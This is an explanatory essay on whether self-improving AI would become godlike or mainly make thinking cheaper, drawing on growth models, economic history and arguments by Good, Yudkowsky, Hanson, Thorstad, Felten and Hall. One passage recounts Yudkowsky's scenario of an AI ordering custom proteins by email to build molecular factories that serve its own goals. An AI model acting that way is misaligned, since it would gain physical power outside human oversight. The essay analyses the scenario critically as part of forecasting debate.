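# Would self-improving AI be godlike, or only make thinking cheaper as Moore's Law made computing cheaper?

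## What a deflationary technology is and what godlike would mean

AI companies now use their own AI systems to do part of the research behind the next ones. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and they disagree about where it leads. Some expect each generation to build a stronger successor sooner than the last one did, until AI can do almost anything that physics permits. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes this view as AI becoming "godlike nearly instantaneously" once it passes some threshold. Others expect AI to make thinking cheaper every year, as chips did for calculation, with large effects that spread over decades. Both camps use their main terms in more than one sense, so this section defines them first.

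### Cheap light and cheap computing

In the 1300s, a million lumen-hours of artificial light cost about £34,000 in Britain, in year-2000 prices. An old 100-watt bulb gives off that much light in about 625 hours. By 2023 the same amount cost £2.15, according to Our World in Data's *Light at Night*. The price fell about 16,000-fold, or roughly 1.4 per cent a year for seven centuries. The series, by the economic historians Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson, combines the price of fuel, the price of lamps and the amount of light each lamp got from its fuel, and adjusts for inflation.

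A deflationary technology here means one whose main effect is to lower the quality-adjusted price of a task year after year. It does not mean one that causes a general fall in prices across the economy. The quality adjustment matters because a statistician who follows the prices of candles, then kerosene, then bulbs will miss most of the fall in the price of light. Each new source gives far more light for the money. Nordhaus (1994) estimated in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* that traditional indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century.

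AI already behaves this way. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell about 13-fold a year. At that pace, the fall in the price of light over seven centuries would have taken under four years. The price of a given level of performance falls fastest at first, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. A test score is also simpler to produce than a finished piece of work, which needs retries and somebody to check it. Even so, AI clearly makes some thinking cheaper, and the disagreement is over whether that will remain its main effect.

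Moore's Law is the best-known series of this kind. Intel's *Press Kit* defines it as the observation that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit doubles every two years with minimal rise in cost. Gordon Moore's original version, published in the trade magazine Electronics (1965) before he co-founded Intel, concerned the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. His evidence was a line through five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years, which reduces growth over ten years from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of 32.

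Moore's forecast included price from the beginning. He expected a component in 1970 to cost a tenth of what it cost in 1965. People therefore also use "Moore's Law" loosely for the matching fall in the price of computing. Neither version covers how useful the extra transistors are.

A general-purpose technology, such as steam power or electricity, is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. "General-purpose" refers to breadth of use and "deflationary" to price, and computing was both. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) observes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to change how people live. Much of the argument about AI is over whether it would have to take as long.

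### When improvement counts as recursive

On its loosest definition, recursive self-improvement means that a technology contributes to its own improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this could cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity, including hammers, which smiths use to forge better hammers. The strictest definition, which the paper takes from Favaro and Clark, covers only a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Most people mean something in between, where AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems better. How much of that research they must do before the term applies is unsettled.

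*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "improver" for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates and applies changes to an AI system. It counts improvement as recursive only when the improver itself also gets better. A fixed improver can produce better and better systems for years without any of that improvement being recursive in this sense. This definition excludes much of what people loosely call self-improvement, because an AI system that gets better at answering questions or booking flights need not get better at improving AI.

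Even a system that can improve itself may do so only once. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that turns source code into fast machine code. When it compiles its own source code, it produces a faster copy of itself, and the process ends there. Yudkowsky compares this to buying one bond and never reinvesting the interest.

### Four claims that people run together

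Arguments about self-improving AI tend to slide from one of these claims to another:

1. AI helps with AI research.
2. AI does all of AI research.
3. Progress then keeps speeding up unaided, with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs.
4. Capability becomes practically unlimited.

None of them entails the next. I. J. Good's founding argument of 1965 went straight from machines that design better machines to an "intelligence explosion", which he said would "unquestionably" follow. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues instead that the steps are distinct: delegating a task ≠ automating it ≠ automating the whole process ≠ faster progress ≠ recursive self-improvement ≠ an intelligence explosion.

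AI can help with research without automating all of it. For example, it can write all of a laboratory's code while people still decide which experiments should get computing power. Narayanan expects this to last, with AI taking over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task and people keeping the work between the tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. Better systems could prove this forecast wrong, but the distinction between help and full automation doesn't depend on it. Companies might also go on employing people for research that AI could do, because of regulation or slowness, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

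Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration either. A laboratory with no people in it can slow down if good ideas get harder to find faster than its artificial researchers get better at finding them. It can also run short of experimental compute, the computing power used to test ideas. People notice less often that acceleration doesn't require full automation. Progress could in principle speed itself up while humans still do part of the work, as long as it doesn't need more and more of them. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as acceleration that can continue without growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs.

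As for the last step, acceleration can be real and still stop early. Suppose that training an AI system takes two necessary processes, each using half the computing, and that AI gets extremely good at improving one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing at all, training as a whole would be only twice as efficient. The other process would then be a weak link, a necessary task that improves slowly and so limits the whole. Some parts of the work also have little room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues observe that if the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves half of the possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double.

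Acceleration might also stay confined to narrow capabilities, those useful for optimising AI itself and for similar work that is easy to check. The broad capabilities that matter for the wider economy could lag well behind. An AI company might then make very rapid progress on its own training code while very little changed in hospitals or on building sites.

### Three growth paths

The claim about unaided acceleration has an exact form. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing a given level of AI capability needs: A triples when the same result takes a third of the computing. Hold the number of people and chips fixed, and suppose that the pace of progress depends only on how far progress has already got:

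dA/dt = A^e

The exponent e is an elasticity, which means that when A rises by 1 per cent, progress per unit of time rises by e per cent. If A starts at 1, three values of e lead to three quite different futures.

| Time | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 9 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 12.25 | 148 | infinite |

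How long A takes to double depends on e. With e at 0.5, each doubling takes about 41 per cent longer than the one before, so A grows for ever but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. With e at 1, every doubling takes 0.69 units of time, which is ordinary exponential growth. With e at 1.2, the first doubling takes 0.65 units and each later one takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. These shrinking intervals add up to 5 units, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on adds up to one, so A doubles infinitely many times before time 5.

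The first row after the start deserves a second look. At time 1 the three paths stand at 2.25, 2.7 and 3.1, a spread that ordinary measurement error could swallow. Three units later they differ by a factor of hundreds. Anyone who tries to read the exponent off a short run of early data has a hard job, and e may not hold still in the meantime. (The rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues currently puts AI short of self-sustaining acceleration, with the loop getting stronger.)

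"Intelligence explosion" has two meanings. It ordinarily means a very rapid, runaway rise in AI capability. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses it this way, describing a runaway feedback loop and extremely fast progress. In the strict mathematical sense, it means that capability reaches infinity in finite time. Acceleration can sustain itself without this happening. For example, if capability A rose by A times its own logarithm per unit of time, its percentage growth rate would increase forever from any starting point above 1, but A would still be finite on every date.

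Plain exponential growth is not an explosion either. In a blog series for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a savings account at 1 per cent interest, which grows exponentially without ever making its owner suddenly rich. Computing power grew far faster, by a factor of about ten billion over some fifty years, and Felten judges that this was a big deal but did not change the basic nature of human life.

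### Why the fast path has to end

No physical system can follow the third path to its end, because infinite algorithmic efficiency would mean getting a result with no computing at all. The equation stops describing real research long before that. It assumes that e stays constant while A grows without limit, but real research uses up its easy improvements and is held back by whatever it lacks. Adding hardware raises the limit without removing it. In *The future of growth*, Magnus Vinding cites calculations by the physicist Seth Lloyd, according to which a continued Moore's Law would run into theoretical limits to computation.

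Felten goes further in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* and doubts that anything much like the third path occurs, arguing that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on the post that human history is a counterexample. He said that population once grew at 0.001 per cent a year, later at 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 per cent, and that growth in almost every measure of human output has sped up in the same way over the long run. Christiano agreed that such growth must hit limits, and noted that output has grown only about exponentially since 1950. He saw the remaining question as whether technology still has room for growth of 10 or 100 per cent a year before it reaches those limits.

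Christiano has the stronger argument here. "It can't go on for ever" is true of every growth process, whether it stops after a tenfold gain or a billionfold one, so it doesn't settle the dispute about AI, which is over how far growth goes before its conditions fail. Another reader of the post, Kevin Kenny, pointed out that many processes that look exponential are really S-shaped, and that the bend is almost impossible to predict until it is very near.

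### Grades of godlike

People use "godlike" to mean anything from very good to all-powerful. Smith, summarising the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes AI as going from "useless to godlike at math", which is a claim about one subject. Whether AI would be godlike is worth debating only if the term is divided into levels that someone could check.

The weakest AI worth calling godlike would be better than the best human in every field. An AI that still lost to people in one field would not qualify. Williams describes the expectation as AI that far outdoes the ablest people at nearly all kinds of mental work. Success in mathematics alone is therefore not enough, even though AI has now solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in the subject, in 88 hours.

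A higher grade is a century of real-world progress in a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe "a century in a decade", which is ten times the normal pace, and a century in five years would be twenty times the normal pace. The evidence would be new medicines, materials and machines that people use. An AI could beat every human expert and still fall short of this grade if clinical trials and factories took as long as ever. But enormous numbers of AI researchers could reach it together, even if each was merely excellent.

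The highest level is godlike capability in the full sense, which means ability so far beyond all of humanity's that little except physical law limits what the system can bring about. One test is what delays the system's projects. It isn't godlike if it has to wait for a government to agree, for patients to finish a trial or for somebody to build a power station, but it may be if it is waiting for light to cross the solar system.

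### Speed and level

How fast capability rises doesn't determine how high it finally gets, as the equation above shows. With e at 1.2, A passes 10 at about time 1.8 and a billion at about time 4.9. If growth instead stopped at 10, the path up to that point would be the same, so an observer who had measured the speed perfectly until then still wouldn't know the final level. The slowing path, with e at 0.5, also reaches a billion if nothing stops it, but it takes about 63,000 units of time.

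Popular statements of the godlike view usually combine claims about speed and level of intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) defines the hypothesis as the view that self-improving agents will "quickly" become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. "Quickly" is about speed and "orders of magnitude" is about level, so refuting either claim refutes the hypothesis, though the other claim may still be true. Williams separates the direction AI is heading from how fast and how far it goes.

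This affects what counts as evidence. A laboratory that finds its research running twice as fast has learned very little about where the improvement will stop. Somebody who thinks AI will mostly make thinking cheaper can accept a short burst of very rapid progress that ends at a modest level. They could even accept godlike capability after several centuries, much as the price of light fell 16,000-fold, but too slowly for any one generation to see the whole decline.

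## The case that self-improving AI would become godlike

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. An intelligence explosion would follow, and "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. Yudkowsky (2013) omits this condition when quoting Good in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, but the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge includes it in *vernor vinge on the singularity*. Vinge also thought that intelligence beyond the human level was the essential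 part of the story. Without it he expected "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which is close to what the other camp now predicts.

Good started with a machine that already outdoes everybody. Later writers start lower, with an AI that is merely good at AI research, and so they need a longer argument:

1. AI research is mental work, and AI can do it.
2. Companies can copy automated researchers and run them faster than people think.
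3. What those researchers find makes better researchers.
4. No ceiling lies near the human level.
5. Greater intelligence gives greater power over the world.

The first two premises alone would give us AI that does research very cheaply, which both camps could accept. The third adds a loop in which that AI improves itself. Whether the loop would produce anything godlike depends on the last two.

### Mathematics as a preview

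The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses the recent history of mathematics to defend the first premise. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human expert in every field, which is roughly the lowest level of ability that would count as godlike.

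The speed of progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. In 2023 AI systems could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem. A computer can often check whether a proof is correct, so an AI system can attempt a problem thousands of times and learn from the attempts that pass. Patel thinks AI systems can learn to do AI research in the same way, because a laboratory can measure whether a new method makes training cheaper. He also cites the evaluation organisation METR, which found that Anthropic was progressing on well-specified tasks twice as fast as a year earlier.

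The philosopher Toby Ord objected that AI is starting to automate proof but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel agrees, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He also argues that they matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so they value inventing group theory more than settling a long list of conjectures, whereas an AI company wants a recipe that works, even if nobody can explain it. Deep learning has needed little new theory in fifteen years.

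The AI researcher Sholto Douglas gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which its inventors published in 2017. By then many researchers already saw attention, its central mechanism, as a way to spread training over many chips and to carry information across long texts. Douglas believes somebody could have put the pieces together two years earlier. An AI with endless patience and a knowledge of every neighbouring field might be very good at finding such combinations. But Douglas knows in hindsight which ideas from 2015 mattered, while an automated laboratory would have to test a great many that didn't.

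### Objections to the comparison

Eleven days later, Patel (2026) replied to critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One of them, Cindy Wu, had written that before AI can improve at a vague goal, somebody must turn the goal into a score that the AI can't game. Wu considers this most of the work of building general AI.

Patel answers that good measures already exist. Developers track a language model's loss on held-out text, which is how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, and they can measure this without human judges. They could also time how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, count the open mathematical problems it solves, or see how quickly an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 works out general relativity. Better learning methods also tend to work on tasks beyond the one they were built for. Researchers built the transformer for translation,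 for example, and it also works well on images.

The loss is easy to compute, but a model that predicts text slightly better isn't necessarily better at nursing or law. The relativity test comes much closer to measuring what people mean by insight, but every trial of a new method would need a new training run.

Wu also argued that somebody must supply the data. Patel has some evidence on this from a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and from synthetic data, which AI systems generate. AI researchers do both without expertise in other fields, so Patel expects automated researchers to manage them too. The study covers the first stage of training, on large bodies of text, and it's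 less clear that filtering would supply the unwritten know-how of people who work on a hospital ward.

A reader named Jim, who uses AI at work all day, said he saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel largely agrees about the present. He says current systems are worse than people at almost everything, and he has argued for a year and a half that they lack basic learning abilities. But he claims that narrow skill at AI research produces general gains. GPT-6 is also narrow, since it can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit Patel's videos. Even so, it beats GPT-3 at practically everything. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

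The video editing example is a problem for Patel's argument. If the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 still left AI worse than people at almost everything, another leap of the same size might leave many tasks that people do better. Cunningham and colleagues build this gap between narrow and broad capabilities into their model. Patel would reply that the leap produces systems that learn more as people do and then improve quickly in every area. That is possible, but AI's record in mathematics can't establish it, because checking works best in mathematics.

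### Copies and speed

The second premise needs much less defending. A person takes decades to raise and educate, and nobody can duplicate the result. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that if workers were software, their owners would train a few machines intensively and copy the best. The first might cost many billions of dollars to build, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Hanson was thinking of computer emulations of scanned human brains, but the same reasoning about copying costs applies to any mind that runs as a program.

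MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how fast AI research effort could grow, measuring it by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would contribute as much. On their 2025 figures, the computing needed to run an AI of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the stock of chips for running AI was growing 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. Gains that developers make after the main training run, such as better use of tools, would raise this to 75-fold, compared with growth of about 4 per cent a year in human research effort.

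With rates so far apart, AI would overtake humans in research effort abruptly, after its share had looked negligible for most of the time before. If AI's research effort equalled one per cent of humanity's and grew 25-fold a year, it would match humanity's in about 17 months and be about 24 times as large a year after that.

Because of these rates, MacAskill and Moorhouse think a "century in a decade" is likely. To convey the pace, they imagine the last century happening ten times faster, starting in 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. They expect mathematics and computer science to advance especially quickly, while the need for experiments would slow drug development and high-energy physics.

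They expect the trends to run into limits. They think the largest training runs can grow about another 10,000-fold before power and other constraints stop them, and they allow a further thousandfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Together, these would increase effective training compute ten-million-fold over a decade. On the same measure, GPT-4 used between 100,000 and a million times as much as GPT-2, which wrote grammatical nonsense. So even with the trends slowing, they project a larger jump than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The estimate leaves open how much progress the extra thinking would produce. Having 25 times as many researchers doesn't lead to 25 times as many discoveries, but it would only have to lead to ten times as many for progress to run at ten times its old speed.

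### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

A growing workforce becomes a feedback loop only if its findings improve the researchers enough to make the next round of findings possible. Yudkowsky calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment and explains it by analogy with a nuclear reactor.

In a pile of uranium, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called k. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The radiation rose this slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come late, from the decay of fission products. The prompt neutrons, which are released immediately when atoms split, gave a k of only 0.9946. If they alone had given a k of 1.0006, the radiation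 would have doubled every tenth of a second.

How fast an investment grows depends on how soon its returns can be reinvested, as well as on their size. One that returns a tenth of a per cent every hour compounds to about 6,300-fold over a year, far more than one that returns 100-fold at the end of the year. An AI would have to wait for gains that depend on new chip factories, but it could gain quickly by rewriting its own code or renting more computing power. Yudkowsky expects an AI to prefer these quicker gains.

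Yudkowsky sketches three outcomes. With k below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle", in which results grow only with the logarithm of effort, so millions of minds like the mathematician John von Neumann's achieve only logarithmically more than one. With k slightly above 1, AI adds gradually to the growth of the world economy and no single system dominates. With prompt k far above 1, the first AI to reach that level becomes far more capable than everyone else. The analogy is loose in one respect, because a constant k, however large, gives exponential growth. For the growth rate itself to rise, k must rise or the rounds must get shorter. Yudkowsky expects the rounds to get shorter because a smarter AI would find improvements faster.

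Yudkowsky admits that nobody can calculate k for an AI, so he uses the fossil record as evidence. Natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors by the same slow method throughout. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 per cent has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading and, if it does, takes 875 generations to spread through half a million individuals. Yet brain size grew at a steady or slightly rising pace, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, progress by such a slow method should have stalled.

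The brain's energy use supports the same conclusion. The brain burns about a fifth of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had brought sharply diminishing benefits, more efficient wiring should have led to smaller brains that did the same work on less food. Instead, hominid brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that better mental algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. During evolution, the pressure on brains to improve came from outside and stayed weak, whereas a self-improving AI would supply the pressure itself, and more of it as it improved.

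This argument faces two serious objections. First, selection for intelligence probably intensified as hominids came to compete with their wits, so progress could have stayed steady even as each improvement became harder. Yudkowsky agrees that selection probably intensified, but answers that the benefit of each mutation can't have shrunk very far, because mutations of tiny benefit hardly ever spread. Second, people may outdo chimpanzees largely because there are more of us and we pass on what we learn. Language would then be a gain that a species makes only once. Yudkowsky replies that humanity may have only just crossed the threshold for passing on knowledge, since people, unlike AI systems, can't copy a skill from one head into another.

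The fossil record is evidence against the idea that every step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. It is much weaker evidence about minds smarter than ours, because natural selection never produced any.

### Room above the human level, and what a mind could do with it

The fourth premise has better support than that. Human brains can perform at most about a hundred sequential steps per second, and most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. People play chess using a visual system that evolved for spotting tigers. It would be a strange coincidence if the difficulty of building minds rose steeply just above the level evolution happened to reach, and Yudkowsky knows of no reason why it should. Chess programs kept improving after they matched the world champion. All this suggests that there is room above the human level, but not that the room is unlimited.

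Yudkowsky supported the final premise, that intelligence brings power, with a scenario. An AI with no factory of its own works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours. It uses the proteins to build molecular factories, which then build faster processors and whatever else serves its goals.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of protein structures in 2020, and no molecular factories followed. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's scenario, since AlphaFold is a specialised program with no goals of its own, but it does show that his story leaves out much of the work between the intellectual breakthrough and the physical result. This premise has the least evidence of the five, and without it a self-improving AI would be a brilliant researcher but not godlike.

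### Growth has jumped before

Hanson's argument rests on economic history and needs no theory of intelligence. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world output since two million BC. A single curve that accelerates towards infinity fitted poorly, with an average error of 10 per cent, and reached infinity in 2004. A sequence of modes, each growing at a steady exponential rate until a far faster one took over, fitted to within 2 per cent. Hanson joined the modes in two ways, by adding them up and by using a formula that lets each transition be sudden or gradual. The table gives output's doubling time in each mode, beside the rounder figures he later gave in IEEE Spectrum.

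| Growth mode | Rounded figures | Modes added up | Modes blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 900 years | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | none | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next, if the pattern holds | a week to a month | 18 days to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

Hanson adds in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that each transition took less time than one doubling under the old mode. A forager who extrapolated from the previous hundred thousand years would not have foreseen farming.

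Hanson suggests that the next jump could come from machines that can do most human mental work. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so no improvement to a single industry could matter as much as a substitute for labour. Companies could also produce these machines far faster than people can raise children.

The forecast is still fragile. It rests on two completed jumps, and the bottom row of the table ranges from under two weeks to four years, depending largely on how one describes the Industrial Revolution. The blended version, which Hanson preferred, also implies an industrial economy that doubles every 6.3 years, faster than the world economy has ever grown. Hanson's explanation was that the change from the old mode was still only half complete. The history does show that growth can speed up greatly after a long steady period.

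Hanson's argument also supports the godlike view less than it first appears to. He says machines only as good as people would be enough, whether or not they then became more intelligent. An economy that doubled monthly would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. That would surely deliver a century of progress in a few years, and it could do so without any machine cleverer than its designers.

Hanson is also a leading sceptic of the sudden, local version. In a passage quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, he describes that version as one AI system and a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, finding a single big innovation in software architecture. In an Overcoming Bias post about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he asks how such a project could out-innovate everyone else combined. He argues that intelligence is a name for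 being good at many mental tasks by means of many good modules, so there is no one place to improve it. Innovators usually sell what they find, and others build on it. Hanson compares the local scenario to someone in the year 1000 imagining that one blacksmith would forge "industry".

Hanson adds that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference. The transformer has since made one, but its inventors published it and the whole industry adopted it, as Hanson expects to happen with innovations. Yudkowsky's local takeoff instead requires few leading projects, secret methods, and improvements that don't transfer from one AI to another. A seven-day lead could then become impossible to close. If improvements spread, Hanson's picture is more likely, and the gains arrive through thousands of firms. Spreading the gains this way would affect who holds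 power more than how much AI can eventually do.

### The assumption about growth

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* challenges the third premise. Self-improving AI would become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human only if its growth kept accelerating over many rounds of improvement, and Thorstad finds no good evidence that it would. The philosopher David Chalmers called the crucial step the proportionality thesis. As Yudkowsky quotes it, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that the improved intelligence can design.

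The outcome depends heavily on whether each gain is the same size as the last. Suppose each generation of AI is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, on some agreed scale. After 49 generations, the AI is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. Now suppose each percentage gain is only nine-tenths as large as the previous one, so that 10 per cent is followed by 9, then 8.1. The early generations are almost the same as in the first case, but intelligence levels off at about 2.65 times its starting point.

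Thorstad expects returns from self-improvement to shrink because easy ideas run out, weak links hold back the whole system, and physical resources are limited. Performance also tends to rise much more slowly than its inputs. In chess, exponential growth in computing has produced roughly linear growth in playing strength. Thorstad adds that the singularity hypothesis is a strong enough claim to need unusually strong evidence, and that its defenders have offered only suggestive remarks.

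Defenders can fairly reply that the evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from human research, where the workforce grows by a few per cent a year. If research effort grew 25-fold a year, progress might speed up even if ideas got harder to find very quickly. Defenders can also reply that the chess result depends on the scale used. Every 400 rating points multiply the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Hanson's two jumps also make a sharp rise in growth less outlandish than Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence suggests.

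None of these answers shows that the returns would hold up for long, which was Thorstad's point. This objection weakens Good's forecast more than Patel's. One or two more leaps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-6 might be enough for AI to match the best experts in every field, and those leaps could happen even if research kept getting harder. To leave all of humanity far behind, AI would have to keep finding large improvements long after the obvious ones had been made, and neither the fossil record nor the history of economic growth shows whether AI could do that.

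## The case that it would only make thinking cheaper

One can accept that AI will take over AI research and improve itself, yet expect a steep, fairly steady fall in the price of mental work rather than anything godlike. The futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) holds a version of this view in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology", but denies that progress will run away, even if AI systems do the research with no human help, because improving AI keeps getting harder. By his estimate, the loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He adds that he could well be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

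Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubts that the dispute matters much in practice. He thinks the AI of 2040 "is going to look godlike" whether or not an explosion comes first. This is a difficulty for Naam's side, because steady progress can also go very far. Anyone who thinks AI will only make thinking cheaper also has to explain why huge amounts of cheap thinking would change so little. Either each additional amount of thinking produces less of what people want, or something other than thinking limits how fast things change.

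### What ten billion times the computing bought

In a January 2018 post for CITP, Ed Felten explained why computing power could grow by about 60 per cent a year, and ten-billion-fold in total, without changing human life as much. People have to find ways to turn computing into things they value, and each doubling helps less than the one before. More computing helps chemists look for drugs and hospitals judge treatments, for example, but health still improves at roughly the rate a savings account grows.

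Felten then applies the same reasoning to AI research. Good had assumed that a cleverer machine would be correspondingly better at designing machines. But designing machines might be like playing chess, where exponential gains in computing have brought only a steady rise in ratings. Suppose that intelligence, I, grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

dI/dt = log I

A machine with an intelligence of 1,000 would then improve only three times as fast as a machine with an intelligence of 10, despite being a hundred times as intelligent. Over a long time T, intelligence would grow roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten has studied complexity theory, the branch of computer science that deals with how much computing a problem needs. He finds returns like these very plausible for machine design, though he doesn't claim to know. He thinks people who predict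 an explosion should have to show that the returns are better.

The conclusion drawn from the chess comparison depends on whether skill is measured by ratings or by the odds of winning, as it did when Thorstad made the comparison. Nobody has shown which is the better guide to a machine's skill at designing machines.

Felten's history of computing has another weakness as evidence about AI. People had to find uses for the extra calculations, which is itself mental work. If AI did that work too, the next ten-billion-fold gain could achieve more than the past fifty years would suggest. How much more depends on what limited progress. Additional thinking helps a great deal where good ideas were scarce, but much less where testing took most of the time, as when a drug based on a sound idea spent ten years in trials.

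### Why a lone AI should become an accountant

In 2009 J. Storrs Hall considered self-improvement from the point of view of a single machine. His essay, the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*, asks whether a human-level AI that wanted to become more capable should work on itself or get a job. (The institute promotes research on nanotechnology.)

Hall estimated that 1 per cent of Americans were scientists or engineers and that 1 per cent of those worked in fields related to cognitive science, which comes to about 30,000 people. He assumed that together they improved AI as fast as Moore's Law improved chips. His figures imply a growth rate of 0.6 a year, compounded continuously, so each person contributed

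0.6 ÷ 30,000 = 0.00002

An AI as good as one of these researchers, working alone on its own code, would need about 35,000 years to double its ability. If it instead worked as an accountant and spent its salary on new hardware every year, its hardware would double in power about every 14 months, the same rate as everyone else's.

The AI would also never reach a point where it should stop trading for chips and software and start building its own. Once human-level AI is cheap, the firms that sell these products will use it too, so they will improve at least as fast as the AI does. Hall gives the example of Intel, which would get better at designing chips just as the AI did. He says the conclusion holds even if the AI devotes everything to improving itself and the world needs only a hundredth as many researchers as he estimated. On those figures, an AI working alone would still take about 350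 years to double.

An obvious objection is that people would run many copies. By Hall's coefficient, a million copies would contribute growth of 20 a year, against 0.6 from the human field. That figure is far too high, because a million researchers with identical training would duplicate much of each other's work and compete for the same computers. But even if they wasted nine-tenths of their effort, they would still contribute more than three times as much as the field's 30,000 people.

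Hall's essay also imagines copying, with the 30,000 researchers building an AI that can do their jobs, starting 30,000 copies and resigning so that their salaries can pay for servers. Hardware improves at the rate of Moore's Law, and Hall assumes software improves equally fast. The AI workforce then grows about 3.3-fold a year and reaches the equivalent of 5 billion people within a decade. Hall presents this as an upper bound and expects slow components and ideas running out to keep actual growth lower.

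Hall was arguing against the idea that a lone machine could become superintelligent overnight, and the accountant argument works well against that idea, though five billion researchers is an odd figure to use in an argument against explosions. The argument also supports Hanson's view that no single project could out-innovate everyone else. But it gives no reason why an economy full of such machines, all buying improvements from one another, should grow slowly.

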